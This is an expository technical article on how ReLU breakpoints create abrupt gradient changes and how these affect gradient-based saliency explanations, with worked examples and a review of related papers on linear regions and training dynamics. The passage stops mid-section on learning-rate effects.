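# Sharp transitions at ReLU breakpoints, on and off the training data, and their effect on gradient-based explanations

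## ReLU networks, linear regions and saliency maps

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose non-linear operation leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The network computes a continuous function made of flat pieces. The output changes at a constant rate within each piece, and that rate changes abruptly where two pieces meet. Many methods for explaining a network's output use this rate of change, so their explanations also change abruptly there. How much this matters depends on where the pieces meet, especially whether they meet close to the inputs that people want explained.

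ReLU came into wide use around 2010 and remains the usual choice in convolutional networks for images. Many transformer models instead use similar but smooth functions such as GELU, which have no breakpoints.

### Why the function consists of straight pieces

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum z. With ReLU, the neuron outputs max(0, z), so it is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs. A network stacks layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and ends with a weighted sum that has no ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

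Take a network with one input x and a single layer of three neurons. All three give x the weight 1, and their biases are 0, −1 and −2. The final sum weights their outputs by 1, −2 and 1:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

For negative x, every neuron is off and the output is zero. At x = 0 the first neuron switches on and the output rises with slope 1. At x = 1 the second neuron switches on and adds a slope of −2, so the output falls with slope −1. At x = 2 the third neuron switches on and adds a slope of 1, so the output stays at zero from there on and the graph has the shape of a tent.

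| Input | Neurons on (1) or off (0) | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | 1, 0, 0 | x | 1 |
| 1 < x ≤ 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 − x | −1 |
| x > 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

This holds for any numbers. Each neuron's output is a straight line on either side of its switching point, so a weighted sum of these outputs is straight wherever no neuron switches. Adding a second layer still gives straight pieces, because its neurons receive sums made of straight pieces, and ReLU adds a new corner only where such a sum crosses zero.

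### Activation patterns, linear regions and breakpoints

The second column of the table lists activation patterns, which record which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. When a network has many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, a neuron in the first layer switches along a flat surface instead of at a point. This surface is the set of inputs where the neuron's weighted sum equals zero. The switching surfaces of neurons in later layers are flat in places but can bend where they cross the surface of an earlier neuron. Together, the surfaces divide the input space into cells.

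Within one cell the network is a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, set out the reason. For a fixed activation pattern, ReLU does nothing except multiply each neuron's sum by 1 or by 0, which amounts to multiplying the layer by a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros. The whole network then reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, and it collapses to

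f(x) = w·x + b

For two hidden layers with weight matrices A₁ and A₂ and output weights A₃, the vector w is the product A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁, and b is the sum of the terms that do not multiply x. The vector w is the input gradient, whose entries are the derivatives of the output with respect to each input feature. It is constant throughout the cell because D₁ and D₂ are constant there. When one neuron switches, one diagonal entry of D₁ or D₂ changes between 0 and 1, and w can change abruptly.

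Stargalla and colleagues define a breakpoint as an input with no neighbourhood on which the function is affine. A neuron can switch without producing a breakpoint. For example, both neurons in the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) switch at zero, but their corners cancel and the network computes x.

This is one reason "linear region" has no settled meaning. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. One of their examples, a network with two inputs and six neurons, has seven activation patterns but only three distinct affine functions. They also proved that counting regions exactly is intractable in general under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. For questions about gradients, the most convenient definition of a linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern.

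*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defends that choice with the mild assumption that two regions whose patterns differ in one neuron never have the same slope. This is supposed to hold for all but a negligible set of weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out an exception: if an entire layer is off, several adjacent regions can share one linear function although their patterns differ. Small changes to the weights do not remove such cases, so "negligible" is somewhat too strong. For gradient-based explanations, this means that a count of neuron switches may overstate the number of gradient changes but cannot understate it, because the gradient can change only where some neuron switches.

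### Saliency maps from the input gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score for one class. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, they could rank the pixels by the size of their weights. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated the score near the given image with a first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function with the same value and slope at that image. This slope is the input gradient, which one backward pass computes. The plain saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel or, for colour images, the largest absolute value among the three channels.

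For a ReLU network, this approximation is exact as long as the changed image stays in the same linear region, but it is not guaranteed to be accurate outside that region.

The maps did contain information about the objects in the pictures. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest and got 46.4% of cases wrong, counting a case as wrong only if all five guesses failed. Their network was trained without location labels, while the winning method, which used them, got 29.9% wrong. However, the maps they displayed were averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture. Unaveraged maps look worse. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes them as typically noisy to the eye, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also calls them noisy.

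A close variant, gradient times input, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value, giving feature i the score xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. Ideally, the scores add up to the output, so that each feature gets a share of it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that they do for every ReLU network without biases, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, more narrowly lists this property as holding only for linear models. With biases, the sum of the scores differs from the output by exactly the region's constant b. This difference may not be small. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that batch normalisation, a rescaling step in many networks, contributes hidden biases that are often much larger than the explicit ones.

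The tent network shows that crossing a breakpoint can change one map and leave the other unchanged. The output is 0.99 at both x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, which lie on opposite sides of the peak. Gradient times input is 0.99 at the first point and −1.01 at the second, where adding the constant b = 2 gives the output. The plain saliency score is 1 at both points because taking the absolute value removes the gradient's sign.

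### What the gradient measures

According to Sarpong and Commey, users ask "which features mattered, and by how much?" The gradient measures only how the output would respond to an infinitesimal change in each feature with the others held fixed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly defines the saliency map as the effect of infinitesimal and independent changes to single pixels.

The two questions can have different answers. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The flowers are not evidence of a rooster, but the gradient may highlight them because changing those pixels could uncover more of the bird and raise the "rooster" score. They argue that the gradient explains a variation of the output rather than the output itself.

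A second mismatch can occur with only one neuron. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it assigns no importance to the only input feature, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the pixels of a whole wheel in a photograph of a bicycle matter a great deal together, even though no single pixel matters much.

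Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no saliency map can, in general, both depend only on the linear region that contains the input and fully account for the output, so better arithmetic will not remove the conflict entirely. With D features, the function on a region has D + 1 parameters (the entries of w and the constant b), but a saliency map has only D scores.

Breakpoints affect gradient-based saliency maps in two ways. First, they limit the range over which the gradient is exact, which extends only to the nearest region boundary. The smallest possible change to a pixel in a digital image is one brightness step, so it matters in practice whether regions are wider or narrower than that. Second, breakpoints are the only reason the map varies between images. Without them, gradient maps would be perfectly stable but identical for every image. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful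 Perturbation* (2017) raises this objection to linear classifiers, whose gradient cannot show what is salient in a particular image because it is the same for all of them. In a ReLU network, the objection applies within each region, where all images have the same gradient. Any difference between the gradients of two images comes from the boundaries that separate them.

### The data manifold and three ways of being away from the data

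A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like static. The manifold hypothesis holds that realistic images lie on or near a much thinner set, the data manifold. Changing the pose or expression of a face, for example, moves the image along this set. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) cautions that the set is not guaranteed to be a manifold in the strict mathematical sense.

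The dimension of the data manifold is also hard to estimate. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) puts the dimension for images of the handwritten digit 1 between 8 and 11, but the eight estimators it compares returned values from about 8 to about 85. There may also be more than one manifold. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence that images of different classes lie on disconnected sets, possibly with different dimensions.

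"Away from the training data" can therefore mean at least three things.

An input that lies between training points but on the manifold is a realistic image that is not in the training set, like a good test image. A straight line between two training images, however, passes through cross-fades, which usually don't look like real photographs. If the two images belong to classes on separate manifolds, every path between them must leave the set of realistic images somewhere. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a reference image to the image being explained, evaluates the network at such in-between inputs.

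An input may also lie just off the manifold while being very close to a training image. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay et al., 2022) describes this using the tangent space, which contains the directions in which an image can change slightly and remain a natural image. Directions at right angles to it lead off the manifold immediately. In one of the paper's datasets, the manifold has 10 dimensions and the pixel space has 1,024, so a random direction has only about √(10/1024), or a tenth, of its length within the tangent space. Adding faint random noise to a training image therefore moves it a tiny distance, almost entirely off the manifold.

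Finally, an input may be far from all data, like an image of pure static or one with pixel values far outside the normal range. Few people need such an input explained. Boundaries that far from the data don't affect the plain gradient at a realistic image, which depends only on the region containing the image. Boundaries close to the image, including those that a small step off the manifold would cross, determine how far the image can move before its saliency map changes.

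### The claim

The claim examined here comes from Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), who write in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks have sharp transitions, which make plain gradient explanations "noisy and difficult to interpret". In an appendix, they add that the transitions at ReLU breakpoints occur both on the training data and in "surrounding regions". They use this statement to support an assumption in a proof, but cite earlier work only for the part about the training data. They don't define "surrounding regions", which could have any of the three senses above. Their claim about where the gradient jumps could be true even if their claim about how the jumps affect saliency maps is false.

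## What counts as a sharp transition

Mehrpanah and colleagues use "sharp" for more than one property of a network. In their appendix, sharp transitions are ReLU breakpoints, where the slope changes. In their abstract, they write that a network with sharp transitions sometimes relies on individual pixels for its predictions, which is about how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A network can have either property without the other, and the two affect saliency maps differently.

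### Four meanings of "sharp"

"Sharp transition" can mean a kink, a large gradient jump, a steep slope or a jump in the output. A kink is any breakpoint, however little the slope changes there. The gradient jump is the difference between the input gradients on the two sides of a kink, and its size depends on the weights. A steep slope is a large input gradient inside a region where no neuron switches. A jump in the output would be a sudden change of value, such as from 0 on one side of a point to 1 on the other.

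The output of a ReLU network cannot jump, because weighted sums and max(0, z) are continuous and any composition of continuous functions is continuous. The weights also limit how fast the output can change. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) point out in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* that, because the slope of ReLU is at most 1, the size of the gradient cannot exceed the product of the layers' weight norms (the square root of the sum of each layer's squared weights). The predicted label can still change abruptly from "cat" to "dog", because the label is the class with the highest score, and the order of two scores can switch while both change continuously.

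A network with two neurons can come close to a jump:

r(x) = 10·max(0, x − 1) − 10·max(0, x − 1.1)

The output is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 1.1 and stays there. The gradient is 10 on this ramp and 0 on either side. The weight norms are √2 and 10√2, and their product bounds the gradient at 20, twice the true maximum. The inputs 0.99 and 1.01 have outputs of 0 and 0.1, but their plain saliency scores are 0 and 10. A narrower ramp requires larger weights, and only infinite weights would turn it into a real jump.

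The table compares this ramp with three other functions that small ReLU networks can compute. "Tent" is the three-neuron network whose slopes are 0, 1, −1 and 0.

| Function | Breakpoints | Largest gradient jump | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5x + 0.001·tent(x) | 3 | 0.002 | 5.001 |
| tent(x) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ramp r(x) | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The first function is as steep as the ramp, but its saliency map is the same for every input. The second has more breakpoints than the ramp, but its map barely changes. A large gradient jump requires a steep slope on at least one side, because two gradients that differ by J cannot both be smaller than J/2. At the peak of the tent, the slopes are 1 and −1, so each has exactly half the magnitude of the jump. A steep slope does not imply a large jump, since the function 10x has slope 10 everywhere.

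Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, make the same objection to counting regions, that several neighbouring regions in a large network may have nearly the same affine function. They propose measuring the area between the network's graph along a line and the straight line that joins the graph's endpoints. For the second function in the table, this area is 0.001 between x = 0 and x = 2. For the ramp, it is 0.5 between x = 0 and x = 2.1. The area measures the output's non-linearity better than a region count does, but it can miss gradient changes that affect a saliency map. A fine zigzag with slopes of 10 and −10 and teeth only 0.01 high encloses very little area, although its gradient changes sign every 0.001.

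The main theorem of Mehrpanah and colleagues links noisy saliency maps to the network's power spectrum, which describes how much of a function's variation is slow and how much is rapid. They focus on how quickly the spectrum falls at high frequencies, and note that this rate depends on whether sharp transitions exist, not on how many there are. The rate does not depend on their size either. In one dimension, a kink with gradient jump J contributes a term of size J/ω² to the Fourier transform at high frequency ω, so a larger J raises the tail without changing how fast it falls. By this criterion, the barely bent second function is as sharp as the ramp. The theorem therefore covers kinks of any size, but a visible change in a saliency map needs a large gradient jump or many smaller ones that add up.

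### How the gradient changes at a boundary

Consider a point on a boundary where neuron j switches and no other neuron does. Let zⱼ(x) be the neuron's pre-activation, meaning its weighted sum before ReLU. All the other neurons stay on or stay off near this point, so the only non-linear step left is the ReLU of neuron j:

f(x) = c(x) + sⱼ·max(0, zⱼ(x))

The term c(x) collects everything that reaches the output without passing through neuron j. The number sⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's activation, max(0, zⱼ). Near the boundary, c and zⱼ are affine and sⱼ is constant. The gradient of f is ∇c where the neuron is off and ∇c + sⱼ∇zⱼ where it is on, so

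gradient jump = sⱼ·∇zⱼ

The matrix form of the gradient, A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁, gives the same result. Switching on neuron j in the first layer sets its entry in D₁ to 1. This adds the j-th row of A₁, which contains the neuron's weights, multiplied by the j-th entry of A₃D₂A₂, to the gradient. Kim and Kim (2018), in *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks*, derive the same product for a network of any depth. One of their factors is a sum over the paths from the neuron to the output, and the other is a sum over the paths from the inputs to the neuron.

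In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient changes by aⱼwⱼ when neuron j turns on, where wⱼ is the neuron's weight vector and aⱼ is its output weight. Suppose a neuron has weights (3, 4), bias −5 and output weight 2. It switches between off and on at the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, and turning on changes the gradient by 2·(3, 4) = (6, 8). The line has direction (4, −3), and 6·4 − 8·3 = 0, so the gradient change is perpendicular to the line.

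Crossing the boundary where neuron j switches on or off can change the network's gradient only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The change is a multiple of the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation zⱼ, which is perpendicular to the boundary because zⱼ is zero everywhere on it. Continuity gives a second reason. The affine functions on the two sides agree at every point of the boundary, so their slopes along it must agree too.

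Crossing a boundary therefore adds or removes a multiple of one fixed picture, ∇zⱼ, in a saliency map that keeps the gradient's signs. For a first-layer neuron, this picture is its weight pattern. In a convolutional network, such a neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so if the patch is 3 by 3 greyscale pixels, switching the neuron on or off can change at most nine pixels of the map. For a deeper neuron, the picture is the neuron's own saliency map, which may cover most of the image. A map of absolute values need not change in this way, as at the peak of the tent.

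Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, used the formula to copy a network from its saliency maps. Their algorithm applies to networks with one hidden layer of h neurons, no biases and linearly independent weight vectors. It draws a random line through the input space and repeatedly halves an interval on it to find two very close points with different gradients. The difference between the two gradients is aⱼwⱼ or −aⱼwⱼ for some neuron j. The sign is ambiguous because a neuron that switches on can change the gradient by the same amount as an opposite neuron that switches off. After h such searches, the algorithm finds the signs by solving a set of linear equations. It needs on the order of h·log h queries, regardless of how many inputs the network has. For networks trained on images, Milli and colleagues instead fitted a copy directly to the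 gradients, which took far fewer queries than fitting one to the outputs.

The gradient difference between two inputs is the sum of all the gradient jumps on a path between them, and these jumps can cancel. Along the tent, for example, the jumps are 1, −2 and 1, so the slope is the same at the end as at the start.

The formula assumes that one neuron switches at a time, which is the normal case. Kim and Kim prove that if the weights and biases come from continuous random distributions, two regions that share a boundary differ in exactly one neuron, leaving aside regions where the output is stuck at its final bias. Boundaries do cross, but a randomly chosen path almost never passes through a crossing.

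The gradient does not jump when neuron j switches if every path from j to the output passes through a neuron that is off, because sⱼ is then zero. For this reason, *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* counts a neuron's boundary only where a path of active neurons connects it to the output. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) similarly relies on at least one path of active neurons through the network in its proof that different activation patterns almost always give different gradients.

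The formula also explains why the boundaries of deeper neurons bend. A deeper neuron's pre-activation is the output of a smaller ReLU network, so its gradient jumps where an earlier neuron switches. The deeper neuron's boundary is perpendicular to this gradient, so it changes direction when the gradient does. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* proves that the boundary bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, assuming that neighbouring regions have different slopes.

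A saliency map can also change abruptly when the image stays fixed and training changes the weights. Varga and colleagues note that the input gradient is piecewise constant in the biases and discontinuous in the weights, so penalizing its size makes the training loss discontinuous. They observed no training problems that they could attribute to this. *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training* (2026) shows that the ordinary training loss is continuous across an activation boundary and that the jump in its gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, much as in input space. However, the output is not generally affine in all the weights between boundaries, because weights in different layers multiply each other.

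### Which neurons cause the largest jumps

Kim and Kim also prove that when the weights are random and the layers are very wide, with clearly different widths, the largest gradient jumps occur when a neuron in the narrowest layer switches. This is because each neuron in a narrow layer carries a larger share of the paths between input and output. In most classifiers, the narrowest hidden layer is the last one.

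They checked this in 2018 on small, fully connected networks with four hidden layers. In networks with random weights and layers of 1,200, 600, 300 and 50 neurons, the last layer caused only 2.3% of the breakpoints along random lines. The average change in slope, in units of the overall standard deviation, rose from 0.48 at first-layer breakpoints to 1.29 at last-layer ones. They then trained a network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and measured the difference between its scores for "9" and "4" along lines between images of those digits. With 50 neurons in the last hidden layer, that layer caused 7% of the breakpoints, with an average change in slope of about 10.9. The averages for the three earlier layers were 2.3, 2.0 and 4.7, so the order of the first two did not follow the theorem.

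These networks are far smaller than current image classifiers, and the theorem does not cover trained weights. But the results show that the least important breakpoints can make up most of a raw count.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim kept only the on/off pattern of the last hidden layer in a convolutional network and learned a new weighted sum of those ones and zeros. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, fell only from 88.7% to 88.3%. They take this as evidence that the last hidden layer's boundaries matter most. The result also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to gradients. The simplified classifier's scores are constant between boundaries and jump at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and its saliency maps would be blank.

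### Where the curvature is

Because the gradient is constant within a region, all second derivatives are zero there. The boundaries have no volume, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the network bends only on the boundaries. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) expresses this with the Dirac delta δ(z), an idealised spike that is zero except at z = 0 and has a total area of 1. The second derivative of ReLU is δ(z), and that of the ramp is 10·δ(x − 1) − 10·δ(x − 1.1). Integrating the second derivative over an interval gives the change in slope, so each spike accounts for one jump in the gradient.

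This causes problems for explanation methods that use second derivatives to find interactions between features. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are each either 0 or 1, the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, so the effect of each input depends on the other. Yet the mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) notes that earlier methods of this kind detect no interactions in ReLU networks. Its own method first replaces every ReLU with a smooth function, without retraining the network, so the interactions it finds are those of the smoothed network rather than the original.

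These statements apply to the network's raw scores. Classifiers usually convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. Because softmax is curved, the gradient of a probability varies within a region, but it still jumps at the boundaries.

### What software returns at a breakpoint

ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, but a program that computes gradients has to return some number there. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use 0. Any value between 0 and 1 would be defensible, because a line through the origin with that slope never rises above the graph of ReLU. At each breakpoint of the tent, using 0 makes the software return the slope just to the left.

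The result can be wrong even where the function has a perfectly good derivative. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which is just x, the software returns a slope of 0 instead of 1 at x = 0, because both neurons are exactly at their switching points. Bertoin and colleagues give a formula that equals max(0, x) for every x but makes the software return any chosen number s at zero:

max(0, x) + s·(max(0, −x) − max(0, x) + x)

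The expression in brackets is always zero, but the software computes its derivative at x = 0 as 1.

With exact arithmetic, this would almost never matter, since a pre-activation has practically no chance of being exactly zero. Computers round numbers, however. Bertoin and colleagues trained two identical networks on MNIST with the same data in the same order, using 0 as the derivative in one and 1 in the other. The weights stayed identical until step 65, when a pre-activation was exactly zero, and then diverged. They also tested 1,000 random sets of weights and compared the two choices on every small batch of training images:

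| Arithmetic | Weight sets with at least one affected batch | Affected batches overall |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 0.05% |
| 32-bit | 40% | 0.0002% |
| 64-bit | 0% | 0% |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the median difference in the affected batches was 25 times the size of the gradient. These were gradients with respect to the weights, but the same backward pass produces the input gradient. Judging from these figures, exact zeros are probably too rare to be a common cause of noise in a saliency map of one ordinary image.

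An all-black image in a network without biases is an exception. Every pixel is zero, so every pre-activation is zero too, and the software returns a blank saliency map whatever the weights are.

### Softplus, a smooth replacement

Softplus replaces the corner of ReLU with a curve:

softplus(z) = (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz))

The parameter β controls how tightly softplus curves. Softplus always lies above ReLU, and the gap is widest at z = 0. *Softplus and Neural Architectures for Enhanced Negative Binomial INGARCH Modeling* (2025) shows that this gap is never more than ln(2)/β. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) gives the derivatives. The slope is σ(βz), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The second derivative is βσ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), which peaks at β/4 when z = 0. The area under it is 1 for every β, the same as for ReLU's spike. Softplus therefore has the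 same total change in slope as ReLU, but spreads it over a range of inputs.

The third column of the next table gives the distance over which the slope of softplus rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The last column gives the ramp's steepest slope after softplus replaces both of its ReLUs.

| β | Peak curvature | Width of the bend | Largest gap from ReLU | Steepest slope of the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4.39 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
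| 10 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.069 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.044 | 0.0069 | 9.87 |
| ReLU | infinite | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With β = 10, the two bends are wider than the ramp and overlap, so softplus removes the kinks but also reduces the ramp's steepness by three quarters. If saliency maps become cleaner when softplus replaces ReLU, the cause could therefore be either the missing kinks or the gentler slopes.

The value of β also means little without the scale of the weights. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by k has the same effect as multiplying both β and the neuron's output by k. A network trained with softplus can therefore recover tight bends by learning larger weights. It can't do this if softplus replaces ReLU after training, because the weights are already fixed. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* concludes that a smaller β makes explanations more stable, but limits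 this conclusion to networks whose weights have the same norms. Mehrpanah and colleagues train with softplus as an approximation to ReLU blurred with a bell curve.

### Listing every breakpoint on a line

Checking the activation pattern at evenly spaced points between two inputs to find breakpoints can miss narrow regions. For example, with a step of 0.5 starting at x = 0, no sample falls inside the ramp.

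Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, present an algorithm called ExactLine. Given two network inputs, Q and R, it returns a list of points that divides the straight line between them into pieces, with the network affine on each piece. It works through the network one layer at a time.

A weighted sum adds no breakpoints, since it maps a straight line to a straight line. At a ReLU layer, the pre-activation of neuron i changes at a constant rate from its value Qᵢ at one end to its value Rᵢ at the other. It reaches zero at the fraction

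α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)

of the way along. The algorithm computes this fraction for each neuron, keeps those between 0 and 1 and sorts them. Between two neighbouring points, the layer's output is again a straight line, so the algorithm treats each piece as a new line for the next layer. Affine functions preserve proportions along a line, so a breakpoint halfway along a piece in a deep layer is also halfway along the matching piece of the input.

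Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method with a made-up network for loan applications. The inputs are a person's age and income in thousands of dollars. The two outputs are an approval score and a premium on top of a baseline charge, and each is the output of one ReLU neuron:

score = max(0, −1.7·age + income + 3)

premium = max(0, 2·age − 1.3·income + 3)

A person who is 20 and earns $30,000 expects to earn $50,000 at age 30, so the line runs from (20, 30) to (30, 50). Along this line, the score's pre-activation rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero one third of the way, at 1/(1 + 2). The premium's pre-activation falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero two thirds of the way, at 4/(4 + 2).

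| Fraction of the way | Age | Income ($1,000s) | Score | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

The outputs change at a constant rate between neighbouring rows, so these four points describe the network on the whole line. The gradient of the score is (0, 0) before the first breakpoint and (−1.7, 1) after it. The difference is the neuron's weight vector, as the formula predicts. A saliency map for the score would show that neither age nor income matters for a 23-year-old on this line but that both matter for a 24-year-old, although the score rises only from 0 to 0.2 between them.

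Listing the points where the slope along the line changes can miss some gradient jumps. The function max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) is zero along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, but its gradient changes from (0, 0) to (1, −1) at the origin, where both neurons switch at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise that their definition allows such cases, because it refers only to the network's values on the line. Their algorithm avoids the problem by splitting the line wherever any neuron switches. They prove that the whole gradient is constant on each piece, and they use this to compute Integrated Gradients exactly. However, the resulting list can include switches that do not affect the output.

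With l ReLU layers of d neurons each, the number of pieces is at most on the order of dˡ. In practice, most neurons don't switch along a given line, and the algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. On networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it took over an hour, mainly because of large max-pooling layers. These layers output the largest value in each patch, so they also create breakpoints when a different value becomes the largest. The intermediate results for ImageNet networks often took up hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Rounding errors can also shift the breakpoints slightly.

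Gamba and colleagues later built a method that steps from one boundary to the next and applied it to ResNets, a common type of deep image classifier. The method finds every region longer than a chosen minimum step. With a minimum step of one millionth, about 2% of the regions it found were at most that long, so it may have missed some even shorter ones.

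## Where training puts breakpoints, and what happens far from the data

Training changes a network's weights and biases, so it also moves the breakpoints. Researchers have worked out their final positions only for simple networks, nearly all with one hidden layer. These positions depend on the size of the initial weights, on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and on whether training includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights.

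### Networks with one input

A network with one input and one hidden layer of h neurons computes

f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + vₕ·max(0, wₕx + bₕ) + c

Neuron i switches where wᵢx + bᵢ = 0, so its breakpoint is at −bᵢ/wᵢ. The gradient jump there has size |vᵢwᵢ|.

Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, calculated where these breakpoints lie before training. If the weights and biases come from zero-mean normal distributions with standard deviations σ_w and σ_b, the breakpoints follow a Cauchy distribution. Half of them lie within σ_b/σ_w of zero, but about 6% lie more than ten times that distance from zero. Distant breakpoints tend to have smaller gradient jumps because they usually belong to neurons with a small wᵢ. If all the biases start at zero, every breakpoint starts at x = 0.

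How far the breakpoints then move depends on the relative sizes of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number α and dividing vᵢ by α leaves the function and the breakpoint unchanged. But at the start of training, the breakpoint moves 1/α² times as fast, and the size of the gradient jump changes roughly α² times as fast. With α = 10, breakpoints move a hundred times more slowly, since a small change in bᵢ hardly affects −bᵢ/wᵢ when wᵢ is large.

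For very large α, known as the kernel regime, the breakpoints stay almost exactly where they started, and training only adjusts the gradient jumps. Sahs and colleagues show that gradient descent, starting from a flat function, converges to the solution that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared jumps. This spreads the bending over many breakpoints. With infinitely many evenly spaced breakpoints, the result is a natural cubic spline, a smooth curve with no gradient jumps. A wide network in this regime therefore has breakpoints everywhere, between training points as well as near them, but each one barely changes the slope.

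For small α, in the "rich" regime, the breakpoints move. A neuron gets a training signal only from the training points where it is on. When its breakpoint passes a training point, the neuron gains or loses that point's signal, and the push on the breakpoint can reverse. Sahs and colleagues proved that a given training point affects a given breakpoint in one of three ways: the breakpoint moves past the point, moves away from it on either side, or settles on it from either side. A point's effect can change during training. In their experiments with moderate α, breakpoints gathered near the training points, and the network nearly joined the points with straight lines. With smaller α, tighter clusters formed at only some of the points, and a cluster could later split or move away.

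This clustering also depended on where the breakpoints began. When they started evenly spread over the data range, the trained network at α = 3 differed from the straight-line interpolation by only 0.03 on average. With a standard initialisation, which crowds the breakpoints around zero, the average difference was at least 0.115 for every α Sahs and colleagues tried. Breakpoints also moved little during training. Networks with the standard initialisation fitted a sine wave badly away from zero, and starting with evenly spread breakpoints cut the test error from 4.1 to 2.3.

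Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, had earlier analysed training when the initial weights and the learning rate are both vanishingly small. Training then has two phases. In the first, the neurons' weight vectors turn towards a few directions that depend only on the training data, while the loss hardly changes. If the inputs are one-dimensional, the breakpoints gather at a few positions. The loss falls in the second phase. For K one-dimensional training inputs, the final function has at most 2K + 1 breakpoints, however many neurons the network has. In one of their examples, a network with 200 hidden neurons usually joined five points with straight lines, but produced a much more complicated curve when its initial weights were larger.

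Maennel and colleagues concede that their limit is too strict to describe practice. In that limit, if all the labels are positive and all the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the trained network is equivalent to a single neuron, which usually cannot fit the data. With small but realistic initial weights, some neurons keep other directions and become useful later.

### How a large learning rate clears the middle of the data

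Gradient descent can settle only where the loss is flat enough for its step size. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in each direction. If λ is the loss's curvature in the steepest direction and η is the learning rate, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. When λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and training leaves the minimum.

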